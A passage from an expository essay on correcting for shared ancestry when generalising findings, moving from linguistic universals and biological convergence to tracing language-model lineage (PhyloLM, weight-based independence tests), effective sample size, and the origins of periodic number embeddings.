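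The family model is crude because it treats Spanish, Portuguese and Greek as equally related, although Spanish is much closer to Portuguese than to Greek. It also treats Mongolic, whose languages began to separate 700 or 800 years ago, like Afro-Asiatic, which is more than 10,000 years old. Jäger therefore added a tree. Each score changes at random along the branches but tends to return to a long-term average. The expected correlation between two languages on one feature is then $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the length of the path between them on the tree and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the feature's score stops depending on its earlier values. The estimated $\lambda$ was more than twice as high for affixes as for adpositions (prepositions and postpositions), so two related languages provide more independent evidence about affixes than about adpositions.

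The table compares Universal 27 with the supposed link between a language's number of speakers and its number of distinct sounds, which Jäger tested on 1,182 languages. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent credible intervals.

| Analysis | Prefixes and prepositions | Speakers and sounds |
|---|---|---|
| All languages treated as independent | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
| Family model, between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
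| Family model, within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Tree model, changes along the branches | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

The first link survives, because a language that moves towards prefixes also tends to move towards prepositions. The family model was too imprecise to detect this, and the tree model fitted the data much better. The second link exists only between families, and languages that gain speakers do not tend to gain sounds. Jäger concludes that a third factor, probably connected with geography, explains the pattern and that a direct causal link is practically ruled out. Ruling it out may go a little too far, since the number of speakers today is a poor guide to the number when the sounds were changing. But the original correlation clearly isn't good evidence of a direct link.

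The tree is an estimate. A program built it from lists of words for 105 basic concepts, and the resulting tree kept 59 of 84 established families together. It also made Greek the closest relative of Germanic, which is probably wrong, and split Afro-Asiatic into seven groups. Because of such errors, Jäger kept the family terms in the tree model. The model also leaves out contact between languages, which was half of Galton's objection.

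### What happened to 191 universals

Verkerk and colleagues tested 191 proposed universals of the form "if X, then Y", correcting for both descent and geography. Their data came from Grambank, a database of grammatical features in 2,430 languages, and each test used between 329 and 2,226 of those languages.

When they treated every language as independent, 174 of the universals, or 91 per cent, had support. They then added terms for each language's position on a global family tree, its distance from other languages, and the broad region of the world it belongs to. Because nobody knows the true tree, they repeated the analysis on 100 plausible trees. Only 89 universals, or 47 per cent, still had support.

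The last test was whether the two features change together over time. It compared a model in which each feature changes independently with one in which a feature's rate of change can depend on whether the language has the other feature. For example, a language might be quicker to start putting adjectives after nouns if it already puts numerals there. Verkerk and colleagues counted a universal as supported only if the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor for the second model was above 10 even at the low end of its range across the 100 trees. This means the data are at least 22,000 times as probable under the second model. Of the 89 universals, 60 passed, or 31 per cent of the original 191.

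| Type of universal | Example of what it links | Tested | Passed both corrected tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A rarer feature to a commoner one of the same kind: languages with a special form for two things also have a plural | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Narrow word order | The order of words in two kinds of phrase: SOV languages have postpositions | 65 | 24 (37%) |
| Broad word order | Word order and some other part of grammar: languages with the verb last have case endings | 72 | 8 (11%) |
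| Other | Mostly two features of word forms | 24 | 4 (17%) |

The corrections therefore weakened some universals more than others. Most of the hierarchical ones survived, but very few of those that link word order to the rest of grammar did. Sweeping claims also did badly, including Universal 27, which in its original form was about languages that use only suffixes or only prefixes. Jäger found good support for a graded version, that more prefixing goes with more prepositions. The two results are compatible, but they show that the wording of a claim can matter as much as the correction.

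Verkerk and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the tree by replacing it with a simple term for language family. The estimated strengths of the 191 universals were highly correlated between the two methods (0.93), but of the 89 universals supported using the tree, only 67 still had support, a loss of about a quarter. A researcher relying on a particular universal should therefore check that it has support under both methods.

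Some of the 85 universals that lost support in the fall from 174 to 89 may still be true. Most of the apparent evidence for these 85 was the same evidence counted several times, and Verkerk and colleagues are probably right that many were artefacts of relatedness and contact. But correcting for relatedness leaves less independent information, so a weak but real tendency could fail the corrected test too.

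### Are the patterns specific to lineages?

In *Evolved structure of language shows lineage-specific trends in word-order universals* (2011), Michael Dunn and colleagues studied how word-order features changed together on the family trees of four large language families. They found that most of the links they detected were specific to particular families. On this view, word-order correlations come from each family's history rather than from pressures that act on all speakers.

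Verkerk and colleagues reply that the combinations predicted by the supported universals have evolved repeatedly, in different families and different parts of the world. For hierarchical and narrow word-order universals, languages also tended to move towards the predicted combination faster than away from it. That is difficult to explain if each family changes in its own way. However, the same combinations are concentrated in certain lineages, and Verkerk and colleagues accept that a universal may be stronger in some lineages than in others.

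The evidence favours some general tendencies, though fewer than linguists once believed. A family-by-family test can easily miss a real tendency. If a family has never changed the order of verb and object, it cannot show whether prepositions would have changed as well. A worldwide test can hide a family in which the link is absent, because it averages across families. Interpretability researchers should therefore report the result for each family of models alongside the overall result, so that readers can tell whether the models without a circuit are scattered across families or are all Qwen models.

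### How models come to be related

Language models can be related in more ways than species can. A fine-tuned model starts from all of its parent's weights, while a pruned model starts from only some of them, because developers remove layers or units and then train what is left. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the outputs of an existing one, so the new model may inherit no weights. Two models with unrelated weights can still have learned from the same web pages.

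Which kinds of common origin matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that training tends to produce an induction circuit, a fine-tuned copy of a model adds almost no evidence, because the circuit formed only once, in the parent. A distilled model that started from random weights adds more, because its circuit had to form again, although under the influence of the teacher's outputs. Models trained from different seeds on the same text are independent evidence only for a claim about that training recipe.

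Developers often do not say where a model came from, so researchers have developed ways to infer it from the outputs or the weights.

### Inferring a family tree from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare populations. A geneticist records how common each variant of a gene is in each population. In PhyloLM, each model is a population, each short piece of text is a gene, and the model's continuations of that text are the variants. If $P(t \mid c)$ is how often the first model continues text $c$ with $t$, and $Q(t \mid c)$ is the same for the second, then their similarity is

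$$S = \frac{\sum_c \sum_t P(t \mid c)\,Q(t \mid c)}{\sqrt{\sum_c \sum_t P(t \mid c)^2 \;\sum_c \sum_t Q(t \mid c)^2}}$$

and their distance is $-\log S$. Suppose there is only one text. The first model continues it with "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, while the second always chooses "cat". The similarity is $0.5/\sqrt{0.5 \times 1}$, or 0.71, and the distance is 0.35. A standard program then builds a tree from the distances between all pairs of models.

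Yax and colleagues had each model continue 128 fragments of mathematical text, 32 times per fragment. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models divide words into tokens differently. The fragments had to be neither too predictable nor too open. Every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so its completions don't show which models are related.

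In a test on five descendants of Mistral 7B whose history the developers had disclosed, PhyloLM recovered the correct branching. When the prompts were fragments of computer code instead, it got the branching right but put the root in the wrong place. Across 111 open models and 45 closed ones, it placed most models near others from their own family. Because it needs only a model's outputs, it is one of the few methods that outsiders can use on a private model.

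The resulting trees are harder to interpret than biological ones. They mixed together OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models, although different organisations had trained them from scratch. Yax and colleagues point out that all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two models may therefore be close because one descends from the other or because they were trained on the same text, and the distance between them does not show which. Biological ancestors are usually extinct, but the sample included Mistral 7B along with its descendants, and the program puts every model at the tip of a branch. Chat services also add hidden text to each prompt, which distorts the comparison. Yax and colleagues left merged models for later work.

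Building a family tree of models from their outputs can also make the correction circular. Two independently trained models might give similar outputs because they converged on the same mechanism. If a researcher attributes that similarity to common origin, the correction will discount evidence that supports the claim that the mechanism is general. Linguists partly avoid this problem by building trees from vocabulary and using them to test claims about grammar. For models, the safest way to establish descent is to examine the weights.

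### Testing independence from weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. An MLP block contains thousands of hidden units, and if we shuffle them along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the model computes the same function. We therefore have no reason to expect two models that started from different random weights to have similar units in the same positions. We do expect this of a fine-tuned model and its parent, because the fine-tuned model started with the parent's units in the same order.

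The basic test has three steps:

1. Pair each unit in the first model's layer with a unit in the second model's layer so that paired units have weights as similar as possible.
2. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units. It is 1 if the first unit matches the first, the second matches the second, and so on.
3. Work out how often a random shuffle would give a correlation at least that high, and combine the results from all the layers.

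A random pairing of five units would put them all in the right order once in 120 tries, and with thousands of units this would practically never happen. The p-value is exact if training treats all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, which form 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was too small for the computer to represent. Llemma, one of the related models, had kept the original order of its units through another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

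Someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that it computes from separate sets of weights. A shuffle has to move both sets together or the model will stop working. The second test matches units between the two models twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It doesn't give an exact p-value, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values should be, and its results on all the related pairs were close to zero.

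This test can also compare individual layers of models with different sizes. Meta reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which of the larger model's 32 layers supplied the smaller model's 28. They also found that StripedHyena-7B shares an embedding layer and some attention weights with Mistral-7B, although the two have different architectures. For a claim about circuits, layer-by-layer results are more useful than a single result for the whole model, because if two models share only a few layers, a researcher can check whether the circuit is in them.

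The main limitation is that Zhu and colleagues treat two models as independent if their initial weights were independent, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. They trained two OLMo models on the same dataset with different initial weights and data order. The tests found no dependence, which is correct under this definition, although the models shared a training recipe. The tests also cannot distinguish a model's parent from its sibling.

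| Relationship | Weight-based tests | PhyloLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detect it, even after long training | Usually places the models close together |
| Pruning | Detect it and can identify the inherited layers | May detect it if the outputs stay similar |
| Merging | Should show shared weights, but not the history | Gives the merged model only one place on the tree |
| Distillation into a new network | Miss it by design | May detect it, without showing the cause |
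| Same training text | Miss it by design | Sometimes detects it, without showing the cause |

It is useful to compare both the outputs and the weights of two models. If the outputs are similar but the weights are independent, shared data or distillation is a likely explanation, though the models may have converged without either.

### How many models a sample is worth

Once researchers know which models are related, they can estimate the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would provide as much information. Suppose $n$ models fall into families of $m$ models each, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two members of the same family in whether they have the mechanism. If $\rho$ is 0, knowing whether one member has the mechanism does not help predict whether another does. If $\rho$ is 1, members of a family always agree.

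With independent models, the variance of the average result is $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for a single model. Correlation within families multiplies it by $1+(m-1)\rho$, because each model has $m-1$ relatives that partly repeat its result. The effective sample size is therefore

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

For 30 models in 5 families of 6, with a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size is 30/(1 + 5 × 0.8) = 6. The next table shows how much it depends on the correlation. The last column applies the bound for independent cases to the effective sample size, assuming that all 30 models have the mechanism.

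| Correlation within families | Effective sample size | Approximate upper bound on the share lacking the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Adding more models from the same five families hardly helps. With 60 models in each family and a within-family correlation of 0.8, the sample of 300 still provides only as much information as 6.2 independent models. Thirty models from 30 unrelated families would provide as much as 30, so it is better to choose unrelated models at the outset.

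The correlation is harder to choose. If all 30 models have the mechanism, the correlation can't be estimated from those results because they don't vary. A researcher could estimate it from related features that do vary, such as which version of the circuit each model has, or report the bound for several values, as in the table. The correlation will differ between mechanisms, just as affixes and adpositions lose their history at different rates. Sun and Toneva's congruity scores were much higher within the GPT-2 and Pythia families than between them. This suggests that for some circuits a family provides little more evidence than one model, though the scores are not correlations of the kind in the formula. If fine-tuning easily destroyed a mechanism, the correlation would be lower and each fine-tuned copy would add more evidence.

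### When models have several parents

A branching tree cannot represent every relationship between models. Suppose models A and D are trained independently, and M is made by merging them and has a correlation of 0.5 with each. On a tree, M can sit on A's branch or on D's, but not on both. Linguists have the same difficulty with English, which inherited its basic vocabulary from Germanic but took thousands of words from French.

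We don't need a tree to calculate the effective sample size, however. If $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between models $i$ and $j$, with each model having a correlation of 1 with itself, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i,j} r_{ij}}.$$

For A, D and M, the correlations add up to 5, with 3 from the models with themselves and 2 from the related pairs, which count in both directions. The effective sample size is 9/5, or 1.8, slightly less than for A and D alone, because a simple average gives too much weight to what M repeats. A weighted average would avoid this loss, but M would still add nothing here.

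Interpretability should therefore adopt the correction for relatedness but not the assumption of a single tree. Verkerk and colleagues already include separate terms for distance and region as well as descent. A comparable analysis of models could have separate terms for inherited weights, shared training data and distillation from the same teacher, but it would need many models to estimate the three correlations reliably. With only a few dozen, it would be more realistic to treat all models with a known connection as one family and accept a cautious result.

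Linguists and biologists have to infer most family trees because nobody recorded what happened. Model developers know what they did, so they could make inference unnecessary by publishing a record of the weights each model started from, any models merged into it, any models whose outputs it learned from, and the datasets used. Yax and colleagues report that developers add a few hundred models a day to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that only a small minority are open about how they trained them. Until that changes, researchers can use weight-based tests to check the records that exist, but not to find out what text a model learned from. For models with undisclosed training data, any estimate of the effective sample size is therefore at best an upper limit.

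## Explaining why a mechanism recurs

Suppose a team finds the same circuit in 12 unrelated models. Whether to expect it in a thirteenth depends on why the 12 have it. If they all learned it from text full of repeated phrases, a model trained on text without repetition may well lack it.

### Four explanations

A mechanism can recur because related models inherited it, because training rewards all the models for solving the same problem, because few other designs would work, or because the training data contain a pattern that almost any system would pick up.

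| Explanation | A new model should have the mechanism if | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | It started from the weights of a model that had it | Starting from new random weights |
| Shared task pressure | Training rewards it for solving the same problem | Making the mechanism useless for lowering the error |
| Limits on what can be built | Its architecture and training method leave it the same few options | Adding a component that makes another design possible |
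| Shared input | Its data contain the same pattern, even if the model gains nothing from it | Removing the pattern from the data |

Several explanations for why a mechanism recurs can be true at once, as with induction heads. Task pressure favors them because they lower the error on text that repeats itself. Architecture limits where they can form, since the circuit needs two layers in an attention-only transformer. A fine-tuned model has the circuit because its parent did.

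Developmental limits can also stop a useful trait from recurring. Currie's *Comparative Thinking in Biology* gives the example of cats, which kill by clamping their jaws around the prey's throat. A gap between their front teeth and molars leaves room for the windpipe. Marsupial predators evolved dog-like skulls at least four times, but no known marsupial evolved a cat-like one. This may be because marsupial molars all emerge from a single point on each side of the jaw, whereas cat molars emerge from several. Or it may be because a newborn marsupial needs a strong jaw to climb to its mother's pouch, so the skull has to develop early and has less freedom to vary. Someone who considered only the advantages of a throat clamp would have wrongly expected some marsupials to evolve cat-like skulls.

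Task pressure alone does not guarantee a shared mechanism. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies abstract machines that use hidden states to turn a sequence of inputs into outputs. For some behaviours, there are machines that produce the same outputs but have no common simpler version, even approximately. In linear machines, the hidden state is a vector that each input transforms linearly. If a behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions, however, all the smallest linear machines that come close enough to producing it have nearly the same structure. Convergence therefore follows from the task together with a limit on the design. Nobody has yet found such minimal linear machines inside trained networks, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to those networks.

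### Camera eyes and a shared gene

Vertebrates and cephalopods (squid, octopuses and their relatives) both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues, 2025) states that their last common ancestor had no image-forming eye. The two groups therefore evolved camera eyes separately. Task pressure is a plausible reason, since a sharp image is useful to almost any animal that hunts or hides. The laws of optics probably contributed too, because they allow only a few ways to form a sharp image.

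Squid and vertebrate eyes differ in ways that fit separate origins. In a squid, light falls directly on the light-sensitive cells, but in a vertebrate it first passes through several layers of other cells. The vertebrate retina also processes the signal before sending it to the brain. In a bobtail squid, much of the equivalent processing seems to happen in the optic lobes of the brain, where Gavriouchkina and colleagues found 26 cell populations, compared with only four cell types in the retina.

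More than 60 per cent of the genes active in an octopus's eye have counterparts that are active in vertebrate eyes. The most famous gene shared by different kinds of eye is *Pax6*. *Primer and interviews* describes an experiment in which biologists switched on the mouse version in fly larvae, in tissues that would later form adult body parts. The flies grew extra units of a fly's compound eye in the wrong places. The mouse gene had started eye development, but the fly's other genes determined what kind of eye formed.

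The gene *Pax6* helps build eyes in both insects and vertebrates, but it is older than eyes. *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits* explains that both groups inherited the gene and that their ancestors separately began using it to build eyes. Its role in both groups therefore does not establish that all animal eyes descended from one original eye. Some biologists drew that conclusion and considered *Pax6* a master control gene, which *Ancestral role of Pax6 in chordate brain regionalization* contrasts with an older view that light-sensitive organs had evolved many times. Biologists call inherited components deep homologies when they are older than the trait they help build. Another ancient gene, *Distal-less*, helps build butterfly eyespots, the limbs of four-legged animals and the tube feet of starfish and their relatives, which are all different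 organs.

The camera eyes of squid and vertebrates therefore evolved convergently, although they use genes inherited from a common ancestor. Gavriouchkina and colleagues suggest that two types of light-sensitive cell and two populations of neurons may also date back to that ancestor. But inherited components do not always keep the same role. *The Pax gene family* reports that *Pax6* is active in the cuttlefish brain and in some eye tissues but not in the retina.

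Models could have deep homologies too. Suppose a developer prunes a model's induction heads but leaves its previous-token heads, then continues training until new induction heads form. The resulting induction circuit would be new, but its previous-token heads would be inherited from the original model. Its formation would be some evidence that training tends to produce induction circuits, though weaker evidence than if the whole circuit had formed from random weights.

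### Explaining by history

Engineering can explain why all wings are fairly rigid, since a wing needs a flat surface to produce lift, but *Homology thinking* (Ereshefsky, 2012) argues that we need history to explain why insects have two pairs of wings and bats have one. On one account, insect wings evolved from the gills of ancient crustaceans, which had many segments. Genes that suppress such appendages were later duplicated, which left only two pairs. Bat wings evolved from mammals' single pair of forelimbs.

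Ereshefsky claims that explanations by descent are more detailed than explanations by function. The category "wing" includes more than 20 kinds that evolved separately, so it has to be more varied than any one of them. We can predict that a newly discovered animal's wings contain hollow bones if we know that it is a bird, but not if we know only that it has wings.

History can also explain details that have no function. Most grasshoppers in one family sing by rubbing their hind legs against their forewings. One species sings with its mandibles instead, but still moves its hind legs in the usual way, without touching the wings. This useless movement is good evidence that the species inherited its song and changed how it produces the sound. An odd, useless detail shared by two models would likewise suggest that one descends from the other, or that both descend from a third.

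Ereshefsky's point applies well to models with a common parent. If we know that a model is a fine-tuned copy of GPT-2, we can predict which heads are likely to perform induction, whereas knowing only that it learned from repetitive text lets us predict at most that some heads will. History also matters for separately trained networks. In the July 2026 experiment on tiny transformers, the task explained why every successful network had an induction circuit, and the starting weights explained which of the three it had.

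### Convergence as evidence

Shared descent cannot explain why a mechanism appears in models with no common ancestor. Currie (2013) argues in *Convergence as Evidence* that when biological traits recur without shared descent, these convergences are central to confirming hypotheses about adaptation. Biologists collect separate lineages in which a trait occurs in a certain environment, and treat the match as evidence that the environment favours the trait. They then predict the trait in another lineage that lives in a similar environment.

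Different bird lineages, for example, have repeatedly become giant and often flightless after settling on islands, including a fossil parrot from New Zealand that stood a metre tall. Small islands tend to have only one lineage of giants, but which one is unpredictable because it depends on which birds happened to arrive. Researchers can similarly predict that Pythia will have a previous-token head, though its exact location varies.

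Currie warns that this reasoning can go wrong when the description of a trait is too loose. Carrion beetles and hyenas are both "carrion-eaters", but they find and eat dead animals in such different ways that an ecologist may not learn much from the label. Convergent traits also tend to be alike only on the surface. Currie quotes the philosopher Paul Griffiths: "The deeper you dig the more things diverge." This is a reason to expect models to converge on an algorithm more often than on a detailed circuit.

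In *Comparative Thinking in Biology*, Currie discusses three requirements that Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal set for convergences meant to support very general claims: the trait has to be specific, the lineages should not share the developmental resources that produce it, and it has to arise under a wide range of conditions. Currie doubts that even such cases show how repeatable evolution is as a whole, because a finding about one trait need not hold for others. Interpretability researchers likewise should not treat strong evidence that induction heads recur as evidence that circuits in general do.

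Currie and Ereshefsky disagree less than they seem to. Ereshefsky accepts that biologists often combine explanations based on function and descent, and Currie argues that the two have to be checked against each other. For example, if early cats had the gap in their teeth before they killed by strangling, strangling cannot be the reason the gap evolved. Convergence is the more important evidence for claims that cover many families of models, but only after researchers have ruled out inheritance.

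### Periodic patterns in number vectors

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied a feature that recurs in an unusually wide range of systems. Many models have a separate token for each whole number up to several hundred, and store a vector for each token. In the Llama 3 tokenizer, which Fu and colleagues used to train their own models, these numbers run from 0 to 999. If numbers with the same last digit have something in common, their vectors will contain a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. A Fourier transform measures the strength of such patterns:

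$$P_T = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\rVert^2\right),$$

where $e(n)$ is the vector for the number $n$, $N$ is 1,000 and $T$ is the period. A large value at $T = 10$, called a spike, indicates a pattern that repeats every ten numbers.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, language models with other architectures (such as Mamba and xLSTM), and older word embeddings, which give each word a vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

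A spike does not show that a simple readout could recover the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the remainder when a number is divided by $T$, using only the number's vector. They scored it with

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect record. With $T = 10$, a score of 85 per cent means that the classifier gets 86.5 per cent of last digits right.

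The next table compares systems based on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The neural language models had 230 to 320 million weights. All the systems had spikes at 2, 5 and 10.

| System | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet (a recent recurrent network) | 78% |
| Mamba-2 (another recent recurrent network) | 77% |
| word2vec (word embeddings) | 29% |
| PPMI (word embeddings from counts of neighbouring words) | 27% |
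| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | About 0% |
| Raw counts of each number | About 0% |

The LSTM's result is the most surprising because its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. A researcher who looked only at the spikes would have concluded that the LSTM had the feature more strongly.

### Why a spike is not enough

Suppose we group the numbers by their remainder and find the average vector $\mu_r$ of each group. Fu and colleagues proved that

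$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert \mu_r - \mu\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all the vectors and $\Phi_T$ is the total strength of the spikes at period $T$ and its harmonics (the frequencies $1/T$, $2/T$ and so on). The spikes therefore measure how far apart the group averages are. If there are none, all the averages are the same and the classifier has nothing to learn from.

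Fu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that without spikes, no linear classifier can do better than guessing. If 0, 2 and 4 have the values −1, −1 and 2, and 1, 3 and 5 have the values 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, but the rule "negative means even" is right for four of the six numbers. The theorem does hold for logistic regression, the method they used, because when the averages are equal, its best fit gives every group the same probability.

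However large the spikes are, the groups can still overlap. Fu and colleagues show this by giving each number a single value,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where the first term depends on the last digit and the second on the remaining digits. Let $A = 5$. If $B = 0.03$, all the numbers ending in 3 lie between 15 and 18 and all those ending in 4 lie between 20 and 23, so a linear classifier can separate them perfectly. If $B = 50$, the values simply run in order from 0 to 999, and the last digits follow one another in an endless cycle. A linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten intervals, so it gets at most 10.9 per cent right. The spikes at period 10 and its harmonics are exactly the same in both cases, because they depend only on $A$.

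Similarly, in the LSTM, the group averages were far apart, but the vectors within each group varied so much in the same directions that the groups overlapped. The best available ratio of variation between groups to variation within them was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

### Tracing each level to a cause

To find out where the two levels come from, Fu and colleagues kept the same transformer and training method but removed different kinds of information from the training text or from what the model could see of it.

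| Change | Information left about numbers | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| None | All of it | 85% |
| Model sees at most eight numbers together | Surrounding text and a few other numbers | 77% |
| Model sees 64 tokens at a time | Nearby text and numbers | 72% |
| Model sees only one number at a time | Surrounding text | 45% |
| Model sees two tokens at a time | One neighbouring token | 41% |
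| Numbers replaced with a run of numbers from other documents | Other numbers, but no related text | 29% |
| Each number replaced at random, with overall frequencies unchanged | Frequencies only | About 0% |

The spikes survived every change, including the last, so how often each number occurs is enough to produce them. This makes shared input a convincing explanation for the spikes. Being able to read off the last digit also depends on the surrounding text and the other numbers, which each contribute, and the score was highest when the model had both.

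Architecture also matters. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. But when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, the score rose from about zero to 39 per cent for last digits and 85 per cent for odd and even. The original LSTM had fewer weights than the transformer, but these connections need not add any, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The feature's appearance after this change is good evidence that the original architecture limited what the LSTM could learn.

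Task pressure can produce the feature without any ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on addition. For numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits, so the model has to calculate each group of the answer as

$$c_i = (a_i + b_i + \text{carry}) \bmod 1000.$$

These models had almost perfect scores for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. When every number and answer fitted into a single token, the model never had to calculate a remainder, and the scores stayed near zero. The task also differed between these two experiments, so a comparison on the same six-digit additions is more convincing. The feature appeared when the tokenizer split the numbers into groups of three digits, but not when it gave most numbers a single token.

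The features that models learned depended on the number base. Models that added in base 10 learned remainders for 2, 5 and 10, those that added in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15, and those that added in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues explain that 10 and 15 are products of smaller numbers with no common factor, so a model can split the problem into independent parts, whereas 16 is a power of 2. This is plausible, but from their argument about output tokens alone, we would have expected remainders for 2 in base 16. Trying more bases would help test the explanation. If it is right, models should learn remainders for 3 and 4 in base 12, and none in base 9.

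The same feature can therefore arise from the statistics of language or from the demands of arithmetic. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, criticise biologists for treating convergences with different causes as the same kind of evidence. Pooling Fu and colleagues' language models with their addition models would repeat this mistake. The pooled result would show that the feature is common, but not which change to the training would remove it.

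None of these scores show that a model uses the remainders. Fu and colleagues did find that the transformer trained on unaltered text learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement also removed almost everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, so the remainders may not explain the faster learning. To test whether they do, researchers would have to remove the directions that encode the remainders and check whether the model adds less accurately.

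### Varying the cause

Biologists can rarely rerun evolution. They can do it with bacteria such as *E. coli*, but Currie points out that it is hard to know what we can infer from repeated mutations in a laboratory flask about events like the early survival of vertebrates. To study the evolution of eyes or wings, biologists have to rely on the convergences that happened to occur, which usually differ in many ways at once.

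Researchers can test why a mechanism recurs by changing one suspected cause, retraining the model and checking whether the mechanism disappears. A causal claim is much stronger if the mechanism appears and disappears as the proposed explanation implies. By the rule of thumb used earlier, training a model with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens takes about 50 GPU-hours, or $100, so Fu and colleagues' ten data conditions, including the unaltered text, would cost roughly $1,000. Researchers should run this kind of experiment wherever they can afford it, and otherwise describe the cause as a hypothesis.

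For induction heads, the experiment could compare five kinds of training:

1. Train models on ordinary text. They should develop induction heads.
2. Remove repeated phrases from the text. If repetition is the cause, the heads should become weaker or fail to form.
3. Keep the repeated phrases, but do not count the model's errors on the repeated words. If the heads still form, their cause is not the reward for predicting those words.
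4. Change the architecture so that each token's key includes the previous token. This removes the two-layer limit, so even a one-layer model should be able to learn induction.
5. Remove the same amount of text without targeting repetition. The heads should form as usual, which would show that their loss in the second condition was not due to having less data.

Researchers should write down these predictions before training and use several seeds for each condition. In Fu and colleagues' single-token addition experiment, one training method produced a model that generalised to new sums with one seed but not with the other. Removing repetition in stages would also help, because a steady decline in the heads is harder to explain as a side effect of editing the text.

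The results may not carry over to much larger models. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights. All eight scored almost perfectly on remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, which fits the small-scale experiments. But their own 300-million-weight language models stayed near chance for 7 and 9, whereas DeepSeek-V3, the largest of the eight, scored 84 per cent for 7 and 92 per cent for 9. The small-scale experiments correctly identified which remainders are easy to learn from text, but they didn't predict which ones a large model would learn.

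## Revising a claim after an exception

Suppose a team finds a circuit in every model it examines, and then someone reports a family of models that performs the same task without that circuit. The team can respond in five ways. Any of them can be right, but the team can also use the first four to avoid admitting a mistake.

| Response | When it is legitimate | When it only protects the claim |
|---|---|---|
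| Check the measurement | The same test, under similar conditions, also misses the mechanism in a system known to have it | Defenders keep asking for better data but never say what result they would accept |
| Narrow the population | There is a reason for the new boundary, and it also excludes cases nobody has examined | The new boundary excludes only the exception |
| Weaken the form | Researchers recount the cases and give a frequency | "All" becomes "typically", with no number |
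| Redescribe the mechanism more abstractly | The new description still rules out some ways of doing the task | The description fits anything that does the task |
| Give the claim up | The exception is solid and the revised claims have failed their own tests | Never, but it is premature if the exception rests on one weak measurement |

In each of the first four responses, the revised claim has to make a new prediction that could fail. Fitting the exception doesn't count, because the team revised the claim to fit it. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made a similar distinction between research programmes that keep predicting new facts and those that only explain away old failures.

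### Grid cells and interfering rhythms

Grid cells are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that sends signals to the hippocampus. As an animal moves, each cell fires at many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Moser, Moser and Roudi (2014), in *Network mechanisms of grid cells*, compare two kinds of explanation for this pattern. It emerges from connections between many cells in attractor models, and from rhythms that drift in and out of sync in oscillatory interference models.

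The rhythms in question are versions of theta, which *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Location* describes as an oscillation of 4 to 10 cycles per second (Hz) that dominates electrical recordings from the hippocampus of a moving rodent. The interference theory adds oscillators whose frequency depends on the animal's movement. If the baseline frequency is $f_0$ and the animal moves at speed $v$ in direction $\phi$, an oscillator with preferred direction $\phi_i$ has frequency

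$$f_i = f_0 + \beta v \cos(\phi - \phi_i).$$

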